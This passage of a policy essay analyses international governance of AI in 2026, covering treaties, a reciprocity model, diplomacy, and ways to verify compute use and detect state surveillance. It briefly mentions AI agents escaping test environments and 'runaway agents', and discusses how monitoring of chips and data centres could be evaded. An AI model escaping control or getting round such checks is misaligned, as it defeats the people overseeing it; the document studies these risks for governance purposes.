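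International lawyers tend to point to how much existing law already covers. Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, helped found the Oxford Process, a group of international lawyers. More than 100 experts signed each of its statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations against targets such as hospitals and elections, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. Koh said that governments' own efforts to develop such norms had stalled. The group planned to turn to AI next. An article in Just Security, an American forum on law and security, argues that most international rules are flexible enough to cover new technology, and notes that the International Court of Justice has held that the law on the use of force applies to any weapon.

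In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights to privacy and free expression of a man who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The court accepted that police had used facial recognition to find and arrest him. It applied the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty with no specific rule on AI. The case shows that older law can cover this use of AI, but it is weaker evidence that human-rights treaties change what governments do, since Russia had already left the Council of Europe by the time of the judgment.

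Koh does not think existing law is enough. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats the technology leaders' warnings as grounds for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Existing law can forbid much of what governments do with AI and still give too little guidance on how they should build and test it. Silja Vöneky, a law professor in Freiburg, takes a similar view. She told Sonntagsblatt (*KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*) that human-rights law already obliges states to reduce massive risks, even unlikely ones. She also finds it peculiar that high-risk AI has no treaty of its own when other high-risk technologies do.

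Existing rules therefore mostly cover the harm in the domestic case. The Covenant already forbids what the government is doing, unless the government is one of the minority that never ratified it. The government's critics lack a body that can hear their complaint and enforce its decision.

In the external case, the premise is about half true. The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other, and a cyber attack that shut down a neighbour's electricity could well count as force. Lawyers disagree about whether covert propaganda breaks the rule against intervening in another state's affairs, because a breach usually requires coercion. States also arguably have a duty to take care that AI agents on their territory don't harm people elsewhere, as another article in Just Security explains. That duty protects foreigners, so it would help the neighbour but not the 50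 million people in the domestic case.

None of this law stops a great power from training the world's most capable model. Nor does it clearly forbid that state from holding a lead so large that its neighbours give way without an explicit threat. International law governs what states do to each other, and by the time the great power acted against a neighbour, the neighbour might be unable to object. A treaty that limited the training of frontier models or required inspections of it would fill this gap, if the great power agreed to it.

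## Whether authoritarian governments would join

The fourth premise is that offenders would accept the rules, or that others can constrain them if they refuse. A simple model of reciprocity shows how patient a government must be to keep an agreement with a rival, and why patience does not help when the agreement protects only that government's own citizens.

### When the threat of retaliation is enough

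Suppose two rival governments decide every year whether to use AI to attack each other's power grids. A government that holds back gives up an advantage worth 2 and spares the other government harm worth 5, in arbitrary units. The table shows what each side gains or loses compared with a year in which both attack.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A loses 2, B gains 5 |
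| A attacks | A gains 5, B loses 2 | Neither gains |

If the two governments faced this choice only once, both would attack, since attacking leaves a government 2 better off whatever the other does. But they will face it again next year. Suppose each holds back until the other attacks, then attacks every year after that. Let *d* be the value a government puts on next year compared with this one, so that *d* = 0.9 means a gain of 10 next year is worth 9 now. If both hold back forever, each gets 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). A government that attacks gets 5 this year and nothing afterwards. Holding back is at least as good when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5, or when *d* is at least 0.4. This threshold is what a government loses by holding back (2) divided by what it gains when the other side holds back (5).

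Most governments, democratic or not, probably value next year more than 0.4 times as much as this year (*d* > 0.4), so agreements of this kind should often be possible. But *d* also depends on how likely a government thinks the rivalry is to continue. Suppose a government would value next year at 0.9 if the rivalry were certain to continue, but sees a 60 percent chance that AGI will give one side a decisive lead before then. Its *d* is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which is below 0.4, so it attacks. Governments that expect AGI to settle the rivalry soon are therefore harder to hold to an agreement.

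In the model's external case, a small neighbour is less protected. Its restraint might spare a great power a loss of only 1, so the great power's threshold would be 2/1. The great power would then hold back only if it valued next year at twice the present, which nobody does. Retaliation could keep two great powers from attacking each other, but it would protect the neighbour only if allies joined in and made the great power's losses much higher.

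### When it is not

If restraint instead means not searching citizens' messages for critics, the government still loses 2, in lost control, but it spares the other government no harm. Nor is it harmed if the other government retaliates by spying on its own citizens. The government therefore loses 2 every year it restrains itself, whatever the other does, so restraint isn't worthwhile however patient it is.

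An outside party would have to offer the government at least 2 a year, in trade, loans, chips or military protection, and stop if the government broke its promise. A payment of 2 is enough only if it comes after the government has kept its promise for the year. If the payment comes first, the government can take it, cheat, and lose only future payments, so the payment has to be at least 2/*d*. That is 2.5 for a government with a *d* of 0.8 and 5 for one with a *d* of 0.4.

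Large inducements sometimes work. Türkiye abolished the death penalty for peacetime crimes in 2002, while it was trying to join the European Union. But few governments or blocs can offer anything as valuable as EU membership, and those that can do so usually want other things in return.

A rival could also make restraint at home a condition of the agreement not to attack. Each government would then give up 4 a year to gain 5, and the threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.8. Insisting on citizens' rights therefore puts the security agreement at greater risk, which is probably one reason such agreements rarely mention those rights. The Soviet Union did accept commitments on human rights in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, as part of a package that also gave it the recognition of Europe's post-war borders that it wanted, but the text was not legally binding.

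The model assumes that each side notices an attack within a year, and if that took four years, the threshold would be about 0.8. It also leaves out accidents. When an AI agent escapes its test environment and breaks into a foreign network, the victim may mistake this for a deliberate attack, and a policy of retaliating forever would turn one mistake into permanent hostility. The model treats each government as a single decision-maker, although a security service may want something that the foreign ministry does not. Permanent attack by both sides is also as stable in the model as permanent restraint, so the model shows that an agreement could last but not that governments will reach one.

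Finally, the zero in the domestic version is slightly too low. Foreigners sometimes care about repression elsewhere because it produces refugees or because they think it is wrong. That gives their governments some reason to pay for restraint, though voters may not support paying much for it year after year.

### Why dictatorships sign rights treaties

Many dictatorships have joined the UN Convention against Torture, adopted in 1984, although on this reasoning none should join a treaty that protects only its own people. The simplest explanation is that signing is much easier than complying, so a government may sign for the praise. But that doesn't explain why only some dictatorships sign.

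*Political Institutions and Human Rights* (Vreeland 2008) tries to explain why dictatorships that practise torture are more likely to join the UN Convention Against Torture than dictatorships that do not. It argues that sharing some power leads to both the torture and the signature. Where a ruler allows no other parties, few people dare to oppose him, so he has fewer opponents to torture, and nobody can press him for concessions. Where he allows several parties, people can criticise the government within unclear limits. Some go too far, and the police torture them. The parties also have enough influence to demand concessions, and joining the Convention is easy for him to grant.

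James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff argued in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (2011) that dictators sign the treaty and then openly break it to show their opponents that they will do whatever it takes to stay in power. The Convention requires its members to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers, so a ruler who signs it and goes on torturing is in more danger if he ever loses power. Only a ruler determined to stay would take that risk, and some opponents give up when they see him take it. Hollyer and Rosendorff predicted that dictatorships that signed would last longer and face less opposition than those that did not, and found evidence for both predictions.

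Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile ratified the Convention against Torture in 1988, and he left the presidency in 1990. British police arrested him in London in 1998, and the House of Lords relied on the Convention when it held that he had no immunity for later acts of torture. Britain eventually sent him home on health grounds. The personal risk in Hollyer and Rosendorff's model is therefore real, but their theory requires rulers to have foreseen it, and Pinochet may not have.

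Both explanations rely on comparisons between countries that differ in many other ways. Reports of torture are also more likely to get out of a country with opposition parties, which could exaggerate the pattern that Vreeland set out to explain. The pattern is only a tendency, since China, which allows no real opposition party, ratified the Convention in 1988.

An AI treaty might attract the governments that Vreeland describes, because joining would be another concession that required little of them. Hollyer and Rosendorff's mechanism would apply only if the treaty exposed rulers to prosecution, which no existing AI instrument does. In either case, a long list of signatories would be poor evidence that they intended to change anything.

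### The Finnish and Norwegian call

The diplomacy of autumn 2026 fits the model fairly well. On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement on the most capable AI models, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

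The president of Kazakhstan and senior ministers from the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Türkiye signed. Freedom House has rated all four countries Not Free for years. So authoritarian governments will support an international AI institution, at least in principle, even one with some power to verify.

But these governments gave up very little by signing. The companies that train frontier models are mostly in the United States and China, so the signatories were largely asking others to hold back. They could also benefit from the promise of scientific expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in every region. Vreeland's explanation could apply to Türkiye and Kazakhstan, which hold multiparty elections, but not to the Emirates, which have no parties. The Emirates have invested heavily in AI and probably want a say in any rules.

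The statement does not mention surveillance, censorship or repression. Its closest reference to them is the requirement that AI be "developed and used in line with international law". For Kazakhstan, that law includes the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United Arab Emirates never signed.

Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the statement, which is not binding and does not create an agency. Not signing need not mean opposition, since France's foreign minister urged governments two days later to write common rules within the UN and build a system of global AI governance, according to a Chinese-language report on the Security Council by Xinhua, China's state news agency. But no institution can limit frontier models without the United States or China.

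### The Security Council on 23 September

France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a high-level meeting on AI, where the United States gave the clearest refusal of global rules. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to constrain the technology with "new global governance structures", dpa-AFX reported. He had also rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the UN a year earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, so his position predates the events of 2026. He did accept a smaller role for the UN. In The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he calls for the Council and similar bodies to share good practices that help countries build their own capacity.

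China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation and promoted China's own initiative for global AI governance. He also attacked "digital hegemony", apparently meaning American efforts to keep a lead in technology, and asked companies to fight misinformation and submit to regulation. All of this is compatible with what China does at home, where the government already makes companies censor their users. It can easily support a rule against misinformation if it decides what counts as misinformation.

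Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, accepted that people should control AI systems but said that each state should decide how. According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, he listed methods such as limiting the types of target, limiting the area and length of an operation, and being able to switch a system off. He wanted any dialogue to be inclusive, based on consensus, and between governments. Consensus would give Russia a veto, and talks between governments would leave out the people they repress. Repkin also complained, more fairly, that Western governments hold summits on military AI without inviting most developing countries.

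The Indian Express recalls that when the Security Council first discussed AI in 2023, the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Xinhua's Chinese-language summary of the five permanent members' positions in 2026 does not include such a warning. A Chinese state agency might well leave out criticism of surveillance, so the summary alone is weak evidence that the American position had changed. But the American statements in other reports also concerned American citizens' liberty and opposed global control, without mentioning repression abroad.

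Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and invited expert who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, named concentration of power as one of three major threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Concentration of power would include a dictatorship that used AGI to make its rule permanent, but probably not a police force that used an ordinary downloaded model to read people's messages.

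### Washington and Beijing

The United States rejected global governance of AI, then made an arrangement with China the same week. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for them to warn each other about serious incidents. The two governments had not explained which incidents would count or what a warning would contain.

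Such a channel suits reciprocity because each side wants to hear about the other's accidents before it mistakes one for an attack, though a warning may reveal an embarrassing failure or a secret project. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

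Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA, the American state broadcaster, found that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wants the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but he does not mention the military.

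Trump and Xi's unwritten promise to keep people "involved" in military AI may be sincere, but "involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target or that he presses a button when the software tells him to. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine. Xi and Joe Biden made a narrower, firmer promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published that promise.

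Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that does not mention AI but bears on any institution that would judge governments. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders give "paramount importance" to state consent and to the immunity of officials, and warn the International Criminal Court "and other similar bodies" not to abuse their jurisdiction. None of the three countries belongs to the court, according to JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue ‘peace declaration’ at historic summit*, and the court has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. All three countries can veto Security Council resolutions. An AI authority that could prosecute a head of state for surveillance would therefore face opposition from the United States as well as from the two autocracies.

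| Initiative | What governments would restrain | Does it touch repression at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Release of untested frontier models | Only through a general reference to international law |
| Security Council meeting | Nothing agreed | An invited expert raised concentration of power |
| US-China channel and dialogue | Secrecy about serious incidents | No |
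| US-China understanding on military AI | Military decisions without people | No |
| Three-power declaration | International courts' reach over non-members | No, but it would make outside judgement harder |

### Everyone, democracies only, or rivals only

*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes AI diplomacy as taking place at three scales at once. Groups of like-minded states issue joint calls, the United States and China make a narrow deal, and the UN runs processes open to everyone. Each of these can cover different conduct.

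Universal membership is the only one of the three that would formally include the government in the domestic case. It can also address dangers that threaten dictators as much as anyone, such as a pandemic. Amodei asked the Security Council for "narrow" agreements that all states could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, as dpa-AFX reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). If a government lost 0.1 by giving up such weapons and spared the others a loss of 5, a *d* of only 0.02 would sustain the agreement.

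Universal rules on domestic surveillance would run into the same consensus problem as a treaty on autonomous weapons. Negotiations are also very slow. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion piece in The Indian Express by a defence and technology adviser, reports that UN experts first met to discuss cyber security in 2004. They agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015, deadlocked in 2017, and split into two groups, which both reaffirmed the same norms in 2021. The permanent body that followed still cannot bind anyone. Interest in AI has grown quickly. At the 2026 General Assembly, speakers raised it in 128 of 194 statements, compared with five delegations four years earlier. That should produce many more meetings, but surveillance would remain just as useful to the governments that practise it.

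A coalition of democracies could write stricter rules because it would not need the consent of the governments it was worried about. Amodei proposed one in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and called it an "entente". Its members would secure their chip supply, slow their adversaries' access to chips, and use AI to gain military superiority. They would also offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported them. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to stop competing and accept the same offer. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a legal researcher, proposed a similar club with more emphasis on safety. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and use their control over the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting them.

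Such a coalition is the most likely of the three to offer enough in return for restraint at home, since access to chips and medicines could easily be worth more than 2 to a poor dictatorship. It could attach conditions to technology that its members already sell. For example, the United States licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to VOA. But a coalition that wants as many supporters as possible will be tempted to drop conditions about surveillance first, especially for a rich government that can buy elsewhere.

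The biggest problem with the entente is its effect on China, which it leaves out. If China expects the coalition to gain decisive military superiority, it has less future cooperation to protect, so its *d* falls and it has more reason to race or to sabotage its rivals. A coalition limited to safety rules would be less provocative, but China could still organise its own bloc. The adviser in The Indian Express expects this, and notes that Chinese open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. Even the American company Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's runaway agents in July, because comparable American models had more restrictions.

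As of autumn 2026, the coalition also lacks the United States, which would be its most important member. The 20 countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian call could build an institution without it, but they would have few frontier companies to regulate and much less control over chips. The group includes the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so it is not a coalition of democracies.

Rivals can make narrow deals without shared values or many members. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, without agreeing on how either should treat its citizens. The US-China channel could similarly let the two governments communicate directly about AI accidents, and a precise rule on military AI might make war less likely. Of the three forms, narrow deals are probably the quickest way to reduce some of the danger in the external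 case.

Such deals protect the countries that make them, not the small neighbours left out of the negotiations. Two great powers could agree to spare each other while remaining free to pressure everyone else. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan soon after he raised AI safety, and Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. Taiwan took part in neither discussion, though nothing in the account shows that the leaders traded concessions on one issue for concessions on the other.

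These arrangements may also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A government that expects its counterpart's next leader to scrap a deal has less reason to keep it now. Trump and Xi's trade truce also expires on 10 January 2027, and they still disagree about chips.

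Governments could combine the three forms. The adviser in The Indian Express wants middle powers to build rules that both the United States and China can join later, with the incident channel as a minimum foundation. That could work for testing and incident reports, which both countries already say they want to discuss. It is much less promising for domestic surveillance, because including a rule that China would refuse makes it harder for China to join the whole arrangement. Governments that want a surveillance rule would probably do better to put it in a separate agreement and apply it first to themselves and to what their companies sell.

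## Whether breaches could be detected

A government that signs a rule on AI may still break it, and others can respond only if they find out. Amodei told the Security Council in September 2026 that states need ways to verify each other's commitments on AI, Xinhua reported. Most research on verification is about checking how developers build models, but checking how people use finished models is a separate and harder problem.

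To check how a model is built, inspectors ask how much compute and what data went into it, and whether the developer ran the required safety tests. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board uses examples of this kind to define AI verification. To check how a model is used, inspectors would have to learn what people ask it to do. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) explains why governments would find that difficult. People can run copies of a model in many places, and the evidence consists of private messages or state secrets. A small amount of use can do serious harm, so inspectors would have to examine most of the model's use. They would also have to know the context, since a search for flaws in software could help a defender or an attacker.

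### Checking how a model is built

Most proposals track chips, because data and code are easy to copy and hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the owners of large clusters declare what they own and what they run on it. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the declared work took place as described, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centre went undeclared. A breach could go undetected if any one of these checks failed.

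Detection could start with chip records because so few companies can make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. A registry could track each new chip from the factory to its data centre. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but found the buildings for only 15 percent. It attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, so a secret cluster could exist among them.

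Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites because they need cooling equipment, give off heat and draw power through visible transmission lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city. It also considers inspecting aluminium smelters in case any have been secretly converted into data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can't reliably detect sites below about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. Satellite images also can't show what the chips are doing.

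Inspectors on site can count the chips and compare them with the registry. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this is possible now, although it takes a lot of staff and cannot be continuous. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a newer and less intrusive way to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

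The chips themselves could also provide a record of their use. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could keep a log of the chip's work and sign it with a secret key. Some leading chips already have versions of this. Baker and colleagues doubt that they are secure enough, because researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken such features and some hardware flaws cannot be repaired. Replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Each side would also have to trust chips that the other side's companies may have designed.

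Separate devices attached to the chips avoid some of these problems. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A statistical model fitted only to recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods in which the chip was training without permission, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The result is promising, but it comes from one chip running a very small model, and nobody tried to adapt the training to evade the detector. The method also fails if the recordings of permitted work are incomplete or deliberately misleading. At the same rate of false alarms, sensors on 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour, so inspectors would need some way to combine the readings.

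Owners will not want to show inspectors their models. Harack and colleagues propose that equipment in the owner's data centre compute a short digital fingerprint of the code and data as the work runs, and give only the fingerprint to the inspectors. Later the owner would send the code and data to a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. The centre would confirm that they match the fingerprint, run the inspectors' tests and release only the results. Inspectors could choose at random what to test, and if 1 percent of the work broke a rule, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one breach. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a version that would record all traffic into and out of a data centre. The neutral centre is still a proposal, and Harack and colleagues regard its feasibility as a major open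 question.

People who work on AI could also reveal a breach. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, not counting many of the people who build and maintain data centres. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start quickly, but that their success would depend on how many people knew of a breach and how loyal they were. An authoritarian government can also threaten employees' families to keep them silent. Spies don't need the government's consent, but other countries may find it hard to confirm what they report.

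### How soon the methods could be ready

Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They think external monitoring devices could be developed and deployed in as little as several months, while new features built into chips would take several years to spread. But Baker and colleagues think cheaters could get around both the devices and the chip features until researchers make substantial progress. They also note that close monitoring might require millions of sensors.

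The caution seems justified, because Kimpson was still testing on one chip in November 2026, more than a year after both reports. If AGI arrives as soon as Amodei expects, most of the technical methods will not be ready in time, and governments will have to rely on records, satellites, inspectors and informants.

### A hundred thousand chips or seventy

These methods suit the external case much better than the domestic one, as a rough calculation (the author's own) shows. If an H100-class chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed, then 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹. If the great power's training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, those chips would finish it in 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

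In the domestic case, suppose 50 million people each send 100 messages a day and each message is 30 tokens long, for a total of 150 billion tokens a day. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 billion operations per token, or 2.4 × 10²¹ operations a day. One chip can perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the government needs about 70 chips.

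| | Training the model in the external case | Reading messages in the domestic case |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 for 145 days | About 70, running continuously |
| Power, at about 1 kilowatt per chip | 100 megawatts | 0.07 megawatts |
| Compared with the limit for satellites | 10 times above it | Over 100 times below it |
| Share of the world's frontier AI chips | About 1 in 200 | About 1 in 290,000 |

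Seventy chips draw less power than many fast chargers for electric cars. The estimate assumes that the chips stay busy and that the model only processes text, without generating long reports. If the government used a model with 70 billion parameters, it would need about 610 chips, still far too few for a satellite to detect. It would need 10,000 chips only if the model used over a trillion parameters for every token.

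Cameras would add to the total. If 100,000 cameras each sent one image every ten seconds, and an image took as much computation as 1,000 tokens, the smaller model would need another 400 chips and the larger model another 3,500. An order for several thousand chips could well show up in sales records. But a government that wanted to avoid attention could use the smaller model or collect fewer images.

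The great power could spread its training over several smaller sites, which Harack and colleagues assume will become practical. It could also train more slowly at a single site, but with 10,000 chips this would take about four years, and its rivals would probably have better models by then. The more lasting problem is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the requirement fell tenfold, a site with 10,000 chips, which is near the limit of what satellites can find, could finish the training in 145 days. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to become unworkable before the other parts of verification do.

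For now, other states could detect that a great power was training a frontier model by monitoring its compute. The United States and China hold most of the capacity for such training, so an agreement between them would cover most of it. Monitoring would reveal much less about what the great power did with the model afterwards. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years of work, because fuller verification would require armies to reveal too much. A neighbouring state would notice if its electricity failed, but it might not be able to prove who was responsible.

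Inspectors would be unable to detect most domestic misuse of AI. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect thousands of chips working for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. They think chip features and network devices might detect smaller uses, but someone would first have to find the chips or control how they were made. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster. That would include clusters at many universities and ordinary companies, and the monitoring could itself become a form of spying.

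Monitoring network traffic doesn't help much either. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which looks at how to detect AI systems that have escaped control, called watching traffic to companies that run AI models the most reliable method available. But the government in the domestic case has no need to contact those companies.

### The comparison with nuclear inspection

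Altman and his colleagues had the external case in mind when they proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence", and the comparison is fairly good for that case. States declare their nuclear material, and the IAEA checks that the declarations are correct and complete. It keeps accounts of the material, visits sites, installs cameras and studies satellite images. Each practice has an obvious counterpart for chips. The agency also checks the design of a plant during construction so that nobody can add a hidden room, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same for data centres. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines what each of the agency's mechanisms offers for AI.

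Both systems are also better at checking declared sites than at finding secret ones. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the government pursued a secret weapons programme. The agency later gained wider powers of access in many countries, but it has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. An AI agency would probably depend on these services too.

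The comparison is weaker for physical traces. Uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth long afterwards. A chip that has finished training a model keeps no comparable trace, so inspectors need reliable records made during training. A finished model can also fit on a portable drive, and whoever steals it can make unlimited copies, which is impossible with plutonium.

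Nuclear inspectors also work with a stable threshold. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and that figure changes little because it depends on physics. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold for computing power as training became more efficient, and each reduction would bring more buildings and more innocent owners under inspection.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, but not of the weapons programmes of the five recognised nuclear powers. In the external case the offender is a great power, and would probably expect a similar exemption. But great powers have sometimes accepted intrusive checks from an equal. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. That treaty is a better precedent for an agreement between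 Washington and Beijing than the IAEA is.

Nuclear inspections are the wrong model for detecting a government's misuse of AI at home, because an inspector could count all 70 chips without learning whose messages the government was using them to read. European inspections of Russian prisons are a closer model because the inspectors could talk to the people affected, but they needed Russia's consent to publish their findings.

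### What could expose surveillance at home

Evidence of domestic misuse comes mostly from documents and people. Xinjiang is a good test because investigators have used many kinds of sources there and the government worked hard to stop them.

Leaked documents provided the most direct evidence. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the China Cables, which included official bulletins about the IJOP, the police platform that combines data on Uyghurs. One bulletin reported that the platform had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and criminally detained 706. Counting chips could not have revealed this link between software and detention. But the public learned of it almost two and a half years later, and the Chinese embassy in London called the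 documents a fabrication.

Software can leak too. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the IJOP's mobile app and analysed its code in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The code showed what officers had to record and which ordinary behaviour, such as using too much electricity, could lead to an investigation. Such evidence is hard to dismiss, but investigators can't rely on getting it.

Procurement records are more regular, because officials often have to advertise what they want to buy. Journalists used them in 2018 to show that the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua had won more than $1 billion of surveillance contracts in Xinjiang. Such records can reveal a system before police start to use it, though they don't prove what police did with it. They would be less informative in the domestic case, because the government might advertise for servers and technicians but would not need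 to buy the model. It could also stop publishing the tenders once foreigners began to read them.

Exiles can describe what happened to people. For an assessment published in August 2022, the UN human rights office interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge of Xinjiang, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in the facilities there. Their accounts, together with official documents and other evidence, led the office to conclude that China may have committed crimes against humanity. But former detainees usually can't say whether software, a neighbour or an arrest quota led the police to them. Many also have relatives at home whom the government can punish, so they may stay silent.

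UN rapporteurs, the independent experts whom the Human Rights Council appoints, can visit a country only when its government agrees, and they have seldom been able to gather evidence on the spot. On Xinjiang they relied largely on leaks, testimony and other people's research. UN experts can give such evidence more authority, and in June 2020 about 50 of them used it to call for closer monitoring of China. Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, did visit Xinjiang in May 2022, but she stressed that her visit was not an investigation.

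Company logs could be the best evidence, because they record what police asked a system to do. In 2019 the Dutch security researcher Victor Gevers found a database belonging to SenseNets, a Chinese face-recognition company, only because the company had failed to secure it. The database held records on more than 2.5 million people and about 6.7 million locations logged within 24 hours, many of them in Xinjiang.

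Companies that run AI models on their own servers can check their logs for misuse. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system to track the travel of Uyghurs and other people considered high-risk. OpenAI could see the request because the user had typed it into ChatGPT.

Open-weight models remove this source. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a tool for monitoring social media posts about protests in Western countries. The tool appeared to run on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. OpenAI could see only the debugging, and Meta does not receive logs from copies of Llama on other people's computers. The government in the domestic case could have its downloaded model debug the code too, so that OpenAI would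 not see even that.

The only logs would then be on the government's own servers, and outsiders' best chance of seeing them would be a leak or a hack. The IJOP had many users, including officers at checkpoints and in villages, and any of them might have copied a document or an app. A system that reads messages automatically, however, could give arresting officers just a name and address. Far fewer people would know how the system had chosen whom to arrest, and a security service can watch a few dozen technicians closely.

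## How breaches could be punished

Other states can deter a breach if the offender expects to lose more than it gains. The expected loss is the chance that they detect the breach, times the chance that they then impose a penalty, times the size of the penalty. If those chances are 0.3 and 0.5, their product is 0.15, so the penalty has to be nearly seven times the gain.

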